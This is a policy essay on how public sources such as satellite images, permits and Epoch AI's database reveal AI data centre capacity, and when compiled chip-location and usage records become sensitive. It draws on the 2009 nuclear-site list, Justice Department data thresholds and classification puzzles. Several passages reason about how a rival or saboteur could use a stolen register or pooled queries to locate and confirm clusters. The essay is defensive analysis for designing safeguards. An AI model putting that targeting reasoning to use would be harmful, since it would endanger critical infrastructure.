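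Permits often contain details that the images can't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and many local governments post these permits online. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Companies often buy enough generators to cover a site's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest AI sites.

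Next, Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power, meaning the power available to the computers themselves. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be big enough to remove it. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on features such as the number and diameter of its fans, which sharp satellite images can show. It then calculates

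IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies.

The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead).

If a building has 79 megawatts of IT power, each chip draws 1,000 watts and the overhead factor is 1.74, the building has about 45,000 chips. If each chip draws only 500 watts, it has about 91,000. Epoch AI rarely knows which chips a site contains, so it usually infers the chip model from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

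### One site in Nebraska

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated on September 3, 2026, applies these steps to a Google campus in Nebraska. It estimates that the campus has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents of compute, and that it cost $9 billion.

| Building | Began operating | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
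| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |

Epoch AI dates each building from its construction. It assumed that Building 1 began operating six months after its roof was complete. It estimated the date for Building 3 from a picture taken in May, when builders had only minor work left.

The three buildings have the same estimated power, so the large differences in their estimated compute come entirely from which chips Epoch AI thinks Google installed in each. Epoch AI assumes that newer buildings contain newer generations of the TPU, Google's own AI chip, which do more work per watt. If Building 3 had the same chips as Building 1, the campus would have about 128,000 H100-equivalents, over a third less than the published figure.

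The entry also reports that Google has cleared enough land for two more buildings, which Epoch AI projects will raise the total to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. A rival can therefore get a fair idea of the site's location, capacity and expansion schedule without stealing any information. The entry lists Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user, but labels the user "speculative".

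#### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI used a permit to check one step of the Omaha estimate. Satellite images of one building show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives the towers a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

This close match confirms only the cooling capacity. The towers could remove more than 2.5 times the heat that 79 megawatts of computers produce. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling, or the estimate of the building's IT power may be too low.

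At other sites where Epoch AI had a figure to compare with, the cooling model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same data. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that means between about 170 and 330 megawatts, and the range for chips is wider.

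Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Comparing several independent sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

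The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites. Its analyst had also contributed to Epoch AI's project. At Colossus, Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis, Epoch AI's methods put capacity at 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300, but a range that wide makes this a weak test of the method. A simpler inference from substation size did better. The local electricity company had said that one substation at the site would supply 150 megawatts, so the analyst assumed that a third substation of about the same size would supply 150 too. The company later announced another 150 megawatts, which matched the assumption.

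Satellite images can also be more reliable than the owner's statements. The developer Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from April 3 showed that builders hadn't finished the foundations. FAS thinks the steel was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

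#### How much of the world the database covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46 percent, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent.

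That range is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate both the compute at each site and the world total, which it estimates from chip sales. Still, this small research group, using mostly public sources, has probably found between a third and three quarters of the world's AI compute. An intelligence service with its own satellites and informants has very likely found more.

### Does the method work in China?

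*Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's entry on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test because China publishes fewer of the documents that Epoch AI relies on in the United States. In the November 6, 2026 entry, Epoch AI estimated that the campus had 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. In a report published the same day, Epoch AI calculated that this was 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

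Epoch AI used visual clues to tell when each building started running. A satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the image. In June 2025, these streaks appeared on Building 1's cooling towers. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above some of Building 1's towers but not above those of Building 4, where a crane was still at work. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

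For Building 2, Epoch AI used a local government announcement from September 2026 that the building had passed a step called a "completion acceptance filing". Epoch AI allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers, which gave a forecast of December 22.

The weakest part of the Horinger estimate is the chips. Epoch AI assumes they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and that about 76 percent of the racks are in use, which is the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. If Huawei has filled all its racks, the site has roughly 107,000 H100-equivalents.

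The method seems to track construction in China about as well as in Nebraska, and a government can't easily hide a campus from satellites. But Epoch AI has less to check its estimates against in China. It lists regulatory filings among its sources for Omaha, but company disclosures for Horinger. Beijing has also restricted foreigners' access to company databases and could do the same with local building notices.

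### Maps for neighbours and policymakers

Other public maps cover more sites in less depth. The University of Virginia launched a tracker of US data centres in October 2026 (Cole, 2026, *New U.S. Data Center Ecosystem Tracker Brings AI Infrastructure Into View*). Users can click on a facility to see its status, capacity, power, water and local opposition, or switch to a map that totals the data within hexagons 50 kilometres across. The university plans to use the tracker as a basis for comparing American and Chinese capabilities, and a foreign analyst might want to use it for the same purpose.

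More Than Just Parks' *Data Center Tracker* maps 2,182 US data centres and projects, of which 909 are operating, 429 are under construction and 844 are proposed. It cites a public source for each one and gives the distance to the nearest protected land. Most of these facilities are probably ordinary data centres, so an analyst would still need to check which ones are AI clusters.

These maps and images have benefits that would count in RAND's cost-benefit test. In Memphis, xAI, the company behind Colossus, had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. According to FAS, an aerial photograph showed 35 in spring 2025, and xAI began removing the extra ones after residents complained. A rule against publishing such pictures would have shielded xAI from local scrutiny but done little to stop a foreign state with satellites from observing the site.

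### What a register would add

Public sources leave four main gaps. A chip register would fill three of them, depending on which fields it includes, but the fourth would require usage records.

| Gap | What outsiders do now | Field that would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chip models and counts | Infer them from power, owner and opening date | Model and serial number, in the register |
| Small or hidden sites | Search news, permits and images | Site, in the register |
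| Tenants | Rely on announcements and leaks | End-user, in the register, or the cloud company's customer record |
| Actual use | Look for spinning fans and water vapour | Chips in use, times and load, in usage records |

#### Chip models and counts

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about a building's power consumption or the number or type of chips inside. Epoch AI has since made good progress on estimating power, but it still has to make assumptions about the chips, and these depend on other estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership, Nvidia's top four or five customers supplied about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them.

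AI developers rarely disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of the hardware behind at least 40 percent of top models. A register that listed every chip's model would replace all of these inferences. A rival could use it to learn whether the Omaha campus has 128,000 H100-equivalents, 199,000 or some other number.

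#### Small and hidden sites

Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a significant share of world compute. Some of them are in existing offices or industrial buildings, where FAS says the usual signs may be missing. Larger sites can also be hard to spot. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

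A register entry therefore tends to add less information when the site is more prominent. An entry for Colossus 2 would mostly confirm and refine what is already public, while an entry for an unmarked building with 5,000 chips could reveal to a rival that the site exists.

#### Tenants

Even a perfect measurement of a building doesn't show who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that they often keep the arrangement for a particular site secret. A register would reveal the tenant only if its end-user field listed the cloud company's customer, or if a rival linked the register to that company's customer records.

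The identity of the chips' owner could be the register's most valuable addition for a rival interested in military or intelligence work. Satellite images of a rented hall may look the same whether the chips inside belong to a government or a bank.

#### Actual use

Epoch AI's capacity figures show what a site could do at its peak. Epoch AI says average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, but a rival can't tell from that range where a particular site falls, or whether it trains models or serves users. FAS notes that satellite pictures don't show how fast the fans are turning.

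Heat-sensing satellites may reveal some of what a register would add. The company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across, so an analyst might be able to see which data-centre halls are running hot. But a few satellite passes won't provide the hourly readings needed to tell training from serving.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the same gap from the American side. It argues that the US government can't tell how China is using compute without knowing who the customers are.

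### What official confirmation adds: the 2009 nuclear list

A register could help a rival even if every entry matched a public estimate, by confirming that the estimates were right. In 2009, the US government accidentally published a list that offers one way to judge how much such confirmation matters.

The list was a 266-page draft declaration of civilian nuclear sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The Government Printing Office posted it online on May 7. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains the mistake. Most pages were marked "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", an IAEA label with no legal force in the United States. The accompanying message called the contents "sensitive but unclassified", and House officials who didn't know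 this phrase decided that the Printing Office could publish them.

FAS found the document and reposted it on June 1. The Printing Office took down its own copy the next evening, after questions from the New York Times (Broad, 2009, *U.S. Releases Secret List of Nuclear Sites Accidentally*). By then, people around the world had downloaded tens of thousands of copies.

#### What it held

The declaration described hundreds of reactors, fuel plants, laboratories and other civilian facilities, but no military programmes. One of its 14 diagrams showed the layout of a storage area for highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. The text identified the building and vault, but not where the building stood within the complex.

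Most of this was already public, on agency websites or in other documents. The operators of the Turkey Point reactor in Florida worried about the building that holds its spent fuel, but the building's location was already public and it was visible in satellite images. Some commercial details were new, including how much certain plants actually produced in a year. Until then, only the amount each plant was licensed to produce was public.

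A data centre's permit shows how much power a company may use at a site, while a chip register would show which chips the company has installed there.

#### How people judged the harm

Officials from the Energy and Commerce departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that the list's release didn't appear to have damaged national security. The Energy Department reviewed its laboratories and did not increase security at any of them. But officials from all the agencies that had compiled the list still considered it sensitive because it put all the information in one document. *Gov't posts sensitive list of US nuclear sites* (Hebert, 2009) reports that Thomas D'Agostino, who ran the nuclear weapons agency, told the Senate that the list could be an "easy locator" for uranium storage sites.

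Outside experts disagreed about how serious the breach was. John Deutch, a former CIA director, told Broad that it didn't look serious. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council said it was the best list of the civilian nuclear complex he had seen, but that it mainly confirmed what was already known. David Albright, who tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, was more worried, because details of where fuel is stored could help thieves seize it.

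Steven Aftergood of FAS, who had publicised the document, first called it a "one-stop shop" for information on US nuclear programmes, but later withdrew the remark because the list left out military programmes. In FAS's *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage*, he argues that a document that causes no harm when published isn't sensitive in any meaningful sense.

I think Aftergood goes a little too far. A release can create a risk even if nobody exploits it, and GAO finished its work only about six months after this one. The agencies also did not formally assess the damage. They relied on their own earlier reviews, which had cleared the document before it went to Congress.

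But the officials' position is weaker. Under RAND's uniqueness test, putting public facts in one document makes them sensitive only if an attacker would have struggled to assemble them, and the officials didn't show this. The most convincing concerns were about particular details, such as the uranium vault and the production figures, which officials could have removed before publishing the rest.

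#### Certainty, omissions and calibration

Confirmation matters most to someone who has to act on several facts at once. Suppose a saboteur has a list of suspected AI clusters, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being real. If the saboteur picks five, the chance that all five are real is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If an official register includes all five, that chance rises to nearly 100 percent, even though the saboteur learns no new addresses.

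An official list also lets other governments look for omissions. Officials told GAO that other countries might question whether the American declaration was complete and press the IAEA for stricter inspections in the United States, which could take inspectors away from countries such as Iran. A chip register submitted under a treaty would face the same scrutiny.

A stolen chip register could improve a rival's estimates even for sites the register leaves out, provided that they use similar equipment to the listed sites. Epoch AI improved its cooling model by comparing it with the few sites where it had reliable figures, and found true cooling capacities for only two. A rival with the register could compare exact chip counts at hundreds of sites with the fans and generators visible there, and use the results to correct its own model.

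## Where the threshold lies for chip locations and usage records

In 1982, E. Smith posed a puzzle for people who classify US government documents. If the location of one American missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, how should a list of 23 locations be classified? What about a list of 498, or 499? *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which retells the puzzle, gives no answer either.

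Database security researchers had a similar puzzle about an intelligence agency's phone book. The agency's operators will give out any one employee's number, but the complete book is secret. A caller could ask for one number after another, and nobody can say which call makes the caller's notes secret.

The threshold in the silo puzzle depends on which secret officials are protecting. If the secret is how many silos exist, and their records carry consecutive numbers, 23 random records are too many, because an enemy can use them to estimate the total with a typical error of about 4 percent. If the secret is whether an enemy could destroy the missiles before anyone launched them, 23 locations matter much less. Suppose the country needs 50 surviving missiles to deter an attack. A list then becomes dangerous at 451 silos, because it leaves only 49 that the enemy can't find. If one silo holds an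 experimental missile, revealing that single location can be dangerous.

Withholding the agency's phone book also protects several secrets. A few dozen numbers with the same prefix might be enough to work out the size of one team, but counting the whole staff would take nearly the whole book.

### Lists that are "substantially complete"

Classification guides often don't give a number for the threshold. Some guides for communications security, which covers equipment such as encryption devices, left individual inventory reports unclassified but classified any "substantially complete" list of certain materials at a facility. Quist asks whether "substantially complete" means 75, 85, 95 or 99 percent of the materials. Two employees could mark the same list differently and both have a defensible reason.

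Deciding that 85 percent is "substantially complete" is also, legally, an original classification decision, which only designated officials may make. The employees who were supposed to use the guide therefore had no authority to apply it.

Writing "85 percent" into the guide would solve the legal problem but could still protect the wrong lists. In the invented country with 1,000,000 chips at 100 sites, the ten largest sites have 80 percent of the chips. A list of the other 90 sites contains 90 percent of the entries but 20 percent of the chips. An 85 percent rule would classify that list and allow the release of the list of the ten largest sites, even though the second list is much more useful to a rival.

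To calculate a percentage, an employee also needs the total, which the keeper of a national chip register would have but a customs officer with a folder of delivery records would not.

### The Justice Department's numbers

The US Justice Department has set exact thresholds for data about people. Since April 2025, its bulk data rule has banned or restricted certain commercial deals that give China, Russia, Iran and other "countries of concern" access to sensitive data about Americans. These were the thresholds in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) as of August 2026:

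| Type of data | The rule applies to data on more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Three other kinds of biological data, such as large-scale protein data | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

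Location data is "precise" if it locates a person or device to within 1,000 metres. A company has to add up the data it has given the same foreign recipient over the previous 12 months, so splitting one sale into monthly parts doesn't avoid the rule. If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The thresholds also apply to anonymised and encrypted data.

#### Why these numbers

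In the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the department explains that it judged how sensitive each type of data was and set the thresholds a factor of ten apart because it thought anything finer would be too speculative. It asked for public comments twice and followed up with people who had suggested other numbers, but nobody supplied evidence for any particular number. A threshold of 2,000 devices would probably have been as easy to defend as 1,000.

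The department chose the 1,000-metre distance in a similar way. Phone software offers location settings accurate to within 10, 100, 1,000, 3,000 or more than 10,000 metres. The department considered data coarser than 100 metres still risky, so it chose the next setting up.

One of its reasons for low thresholds is that a small sample, which "need not exceed 10 percent" of a population, can reveal facts about the whole population. This is true but doesn't help much in choosing a threshold, because the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on its size, not its share of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share of Americans with some trait to within about three percentage points. The argument would therefore justify even lower thresholds for health and financial data, although the data that companies sell is rarely a random sample.

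The department's other argument against raising the thresholds was that a buyer could pool data from several sellers. If 50 American companies each gave the same foreign buyer the genomes of 99 people, the buyer would have nearly 5,000 genomes, and no company would have reached the threshold. The thresholds the department adopted have the same gap, because the rule counts each pair of seller and buyer separately. Fifty data brokers could each sell the same buyer the locations of 1,000 devices, or 50,000 in total.

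The privacy group EPIC (2024) urged the department not to use bulk thresholds to limit which deals the rule covers. Leaving them out would have closed the gap, but it would also have required companies to check even very small transfers. The department kept the thresholds and said it would monitor whether they needed to change.

One commenter accused the department of copying China's approach. The department replied that Chinese law restricts data exports by default and uses thresholds to exempt small ones, whereas American law allows transfers by default and uses thresholds to catch large ones. The effect of a threshold therefore depends on the default, and a chip register would need to set one for lists that no rule mentions.

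The Justice Department's numbers don't suit chips. Location data from a thousand phones can show the movements of a thousand people, but a thousand AI chips fit in 125 servers and may all be in one room. The rule also probably doesn't cover chip records. The department says the locations of corporate assets or packages fall outside it unless the company links them to the person handling them.

#### No minimum for government sites

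The rule sets no minimum for precise location data from 736 areas, whose coordinates it lists. It covers that data "regardless of volume", so the record of a single phone is enough. There is also no minimum for any sensitive personal data that a seller markets as being about government employees or soldiers, even under a heading as vague as "military personnel who like to read".

The listed areas are mostly well-known bases whose locations aren't secret. The US government publishes a compiled map of them, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Military Bases* dataset, which covers the best-known military sites worldwide. The rule protects what phones inside a base can reveal about the people and activities there, as soldiers' exercise records did on Strava's map. Distinguishing location from activity is also useful for chips, because a data centre's address may be on a public map while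 the hourly load of its chips is not.

### Size cut-offs for clusters

Rules and proposals for AI chips also set numerical thresholds, but these are for which clusters someone has to report, monitor or license. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest one. Its draft treaty would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

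The newest cut-off is in a US Commerce Department rule of November 16, 2026 on remote access to chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based in certain countries or have an ultimate parent there. "Large" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the cut-off is about 760 H100s.

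A regulator could use electrical power instead, as the EU's data centre scheme does.

| Cut-off | Approximate number of H100s | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents (draft treaty) | 16 | The chips must be in a monitored facility |
| 500 kilowatts (EU) | 330 | The operator reports on the data centre each year |
| 1 megawatt (illustration) | 670 to 1,000 | The operator would register the site |
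| 12,000,000 units of processing performance (US) | 760 | The exporter needs a licence |

The power conversions again assume 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The upper figure for one megawatt assumes one kilowatt.

The right cut-off depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and almost five years to reach the upper one. A one-megawatt site with 670 H100s could reach the upper limit in about 43 days, so a one-megawatt cut-off would be much too high for this treaty.

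Cheats could also split a large training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out such a run together, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small ones.

None of these cut-offs determines when the compiled records become sensitive. A 500-chip cluster could belong to a secret military project, while a cluster of 100,000 may already be on public maps. A lower cut-off makes cheating harder, but it also gives anyone who steals the register a more complete list. If a country has 1,000 unlisted clusters, they could contain up to 670,000 H100s in total under a cut-off of 670, but at most 16,000 under a cut-off of 16.

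### A ladder for chip records

No government appears to have published a threshold for compiled chip records. The next table is an original analysis, not official policy, and applies the four mechanisms of the mosaic effect (summing, counting, linking and timing) to increasingly large collections. The last column shows whether a collection could meet the US test for classification by compilation. That test requires a new relationship that the separate items don't reveal and a describable risk of damage to national security.

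| Collection | What register entries reveal | What usage records add | Could it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | Where that chip is and whose it is | For what and by when, if the chip is part of a larger job | No, because a single record isn't a compilation |
| One site | How much, where and whose | For what and by when | Rarely, unless it has a defence customer |
| One operator | How much and where for the whole company, and whose if customers are listed | How it divides chips between training and serving users, and when that changes | Rarely without usage records, possibly with them |
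| One country | How much, where and whose, including small or hidden sites | What the whole country is using its chips for | Probably |
| One country over time | Also by when new capacity arrives | Changes of plan across many companies | Most likely |

#### One chip

Most owners wouldn't mind a rival learning the location of one of their chips. But that chip's usage record can reveal the timing of a large training run, because the chips in the run work in step. The load on one chip shows when the run started, paused and ended, though not how many other chips took part.

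Even this bottom step may be too generous if the register lists serial numbers, because the serial numbers of 20 randomly chosen chips can reveal a vendor's total production. If the register uses random identifiers instead, 20 entries reveal those 20 chips' details and very little about the total.

#### One site

Grouping the entries by address shows how many chips of each model a site has. This adds the most information for sites that aren't on public maps.

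No single entry gives the number of chips, so that number may qualify as a new relationship if totals qualify. The damage is harder to describe for some end-users than others. Officials would struggle to explain how a rival could harm the country by learning how many chips a bank has, but could easily explain it for the air force. Usage records strengthen the case for damage when the site is training a model that the government relies on.

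This may be the most sensitive step for a saboteur. Someone who wants to destroy one important cluster needs to know which building houses it and perhaps which weeks it is busiest, and gains little from a list of the operator's other sites. The ladder's order is much better suited to a rival measuring capability than to an attacker choosing a target.

#### One operator

A list of all a company's sites reveals its total capacity, but outsiders may already know that total better than they know the capacity of any single site. Suppose an outsider estimates the capacity of ten equal sites, with a typical error of 30 percent for each. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a typical error of about 30 ÷ √10, or 9.5 percent. If the errors all come from one wrong assumption about which chips the company bought, the total can still be off by 30 percent.

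The new information is more likely to be about customers and plans. End-user fields could show which customers depend on the company, and usage records would show when the company moves chips from serving users to training.

A rival company would benefit most from such a list, and Obama's order forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition, so the operator step ranks low without usage records. But commercial and national secrets are hard to separate when five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, because the list for one of them could reveal a good deal about national capability. This would justify treating the largest operators almost like countries.

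#### One country

A complete national list adds the small and hidden sites and shows that nothing above the cut-off is missing. Outsiders can't easily reproduce such a list, since even Epoch AI's database probably covers only about half of the world's AI compute.

Officials could point to at least two relationships that a list of chip locations reveals and no single entry does. If ten sites have most of the country's computing capacity, the list exposes that vulnerability. If the list names end-users, it shows what share of the chips is used for military work.

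The accidental release of the 2009 declaration of nuclear sites did no apparent damage, but that document left out military programmes, and most of its contents were already public. It is therefore a close precedent for keeping a chip register unclassified only if the register omits end-users and is limited to sites on public maps.

#### One country over time

Satellites can show when a building goes up, but comparing successive chip registers would show when the chips arrived in it, which sites replaced old chips and which customers moved. A rival with usage records might see five companies shift chips to the same government customer within a month, which could be the first sign of an urgent national effort to build a particular system.

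These changes fit the first part of the US test well, because a change shows up only when two records are compared. The damage is also easier to describe when the records reveal a government's plans.

Old chip counts become less useful because the world's stock of chips grows so quickly, but records of a developer's past training runs can still help a rival forecast the next one.

The number of records is a poor measure of sensitivity. A rival can learn more about a country's plans from five yearly national totals than from 10,000 entries for chips in one data hall.

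### When one record is enough

Some records are sensitive before anyone compiles them. An entry that reads "Air force, 6 Fell Lane, 2,000 chips" reveals an undisclosed military site. Officials can classify such an entry directly, without the compilation rule, unless the only copy is in a vendor's database.

The Justice Department's public list of areas couldn't protect a secret site, because adding its coordinates would reveal that the government considers it sensitive. Leaving the site out of a chip register could also expose it, since a thief may notice the gap.

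A label can also make a harmless list sensitive. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a foreign buyer asks an American company for the hardware addresses of devices that have used the Wi-Fi of a fast-food restaurant in a particular government building. The company sends only the addresses, which are strings of letters and digits. But the buyer had specified where the devices had been, so the addresses count as linked to that location under the rule. Labeling a list of home addresses as belonging to fans of a television show doesn't make it more sensitive under the rule.

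Chip records can work the same way. A thief would learn almost nothing from a file of 50 random chip identifiers, but if the file is titled "Deliveries to signals intelligence contractors", every line in it is sensitive. A rule based only on the number of lines would treat the two versions alike.

### When queries accumulate

The keeper of a register might try to prevent compilation by limiting how many entries each query returns. But if a country has 500 sites and the limit is ten entries, a user can copy the whole register in 50 queries. This is the phone-book puzzle again, and a district court made the same point about one-by-one requests in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*.

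A limit on each user's total is harder to beat, but users can pool what they have. If the limit is 50 sites, ten users who divide the country between them can assemble the full list. They don't even have to plan it. If each of *n* users has seen a random share *s* of the entries, someone who later combines their files can expect to have

share covered = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

When *s* is 10 percent, ten users' files together cover 65 percent of the register, and 30 users' files cover 96 percent. A spy who breaks into an inspection agency's shared drive could find the files already stored together.

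Accumulation also causes trouble for honest users. Quist considers a rule that would classify a collection of 100 different Confidential items as Secret. An employee cleared only for Confidential nuclear data might read one report with 60 such items and another with 50. Each report is within the employee's clearance, but the employee now knows 110 items, which together are Secret under the rule. Quist asks whether the security office should then request a higher clearance or penalise someone for handing over the second report. He concludes that the rule is sound in theory but may be unworkable.

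Limiting the type of answer may work better than limiting the number of entries. An inspector who finds a chip in a warehouse only needs to know whether it is registered there, so the system can answer yes or no. A thief looking for one chip among 500 possible addresses would need about 250 guesses on average, and a long run of wrong guesses is easy to notice. This method suits routine checks, but investigators who need to see patterns across many sites would still need the compiled records, and the keeper would have to limit how many people have access to them.

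### A fixed number or a test of what the records reveal

The main advantage of a fixed number is that people can apply it without knowing what secret the records might reveal. A clerk who can't judge what a foreign intelligence service might infer can still count to 50, and a database can be set to return no more than 50 entries. Companies can also plan around a fixed number, and officials have less room to make mosaic claims that nobody can check.

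An official who picks the number in advance also avoids the problem with "substantially complete" lists, because employees who apply that number don't make original classification decisions.

A test based on what the compilation reveals matches the actual harm more closely than a count of entries does. It would protect the ten largest sites even though they are only a tenth of the entries, and it could protect a single total or a revealing file title. It would also leave a thousand entries unclassified if they all came from a public map. But to apply it, officials need to know what an adversary already has, and two careful officials could disagree. Section 1.7(e) of Obama's order already contains such a test and sets no numerical threshold.

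The Justice Department's rule combines the two approaches. It covers ordinary data only above a set amount, but it covers any amount of data about government sites or data that sellers market as being about government staff. A chip register could work similarly. A senior official would decide what each type of list reveals and record the result in a classification guide as a numeric limit or a restricted field. The guide might, for example, leave lists of up to 20 sites unclassified if they omit end-users and the ten largest sites, and classify any list that compares a whole country's sites at two dates.

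The register's keeper could set the 20-entry limit by testing whether analysts can work out the national total or find a hidden cluster from random lists of 10, 20, 50 and 100 entries. If they usually fail with 20 entries and usually succeed with 50, the threshold lies somewhere between the two. The test would have to account for users pooling their entries, because three users with 20 each could have more than 50 between them. It would also cover only the secrets the organisers thought to test, and a foreign intelligence service might have better sources than the analysts.

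Any numerical threshold would need an expiry date, because public knowledge changes quickly. In its first ten months, Epoch AI's database roughly tripled the share of the world's AI compute it covered. An entry that revealed a hidden cluster at the start of that period could have been on a public map by the end. Old lists can also become more revealing as language models make it easier to link them with other data.
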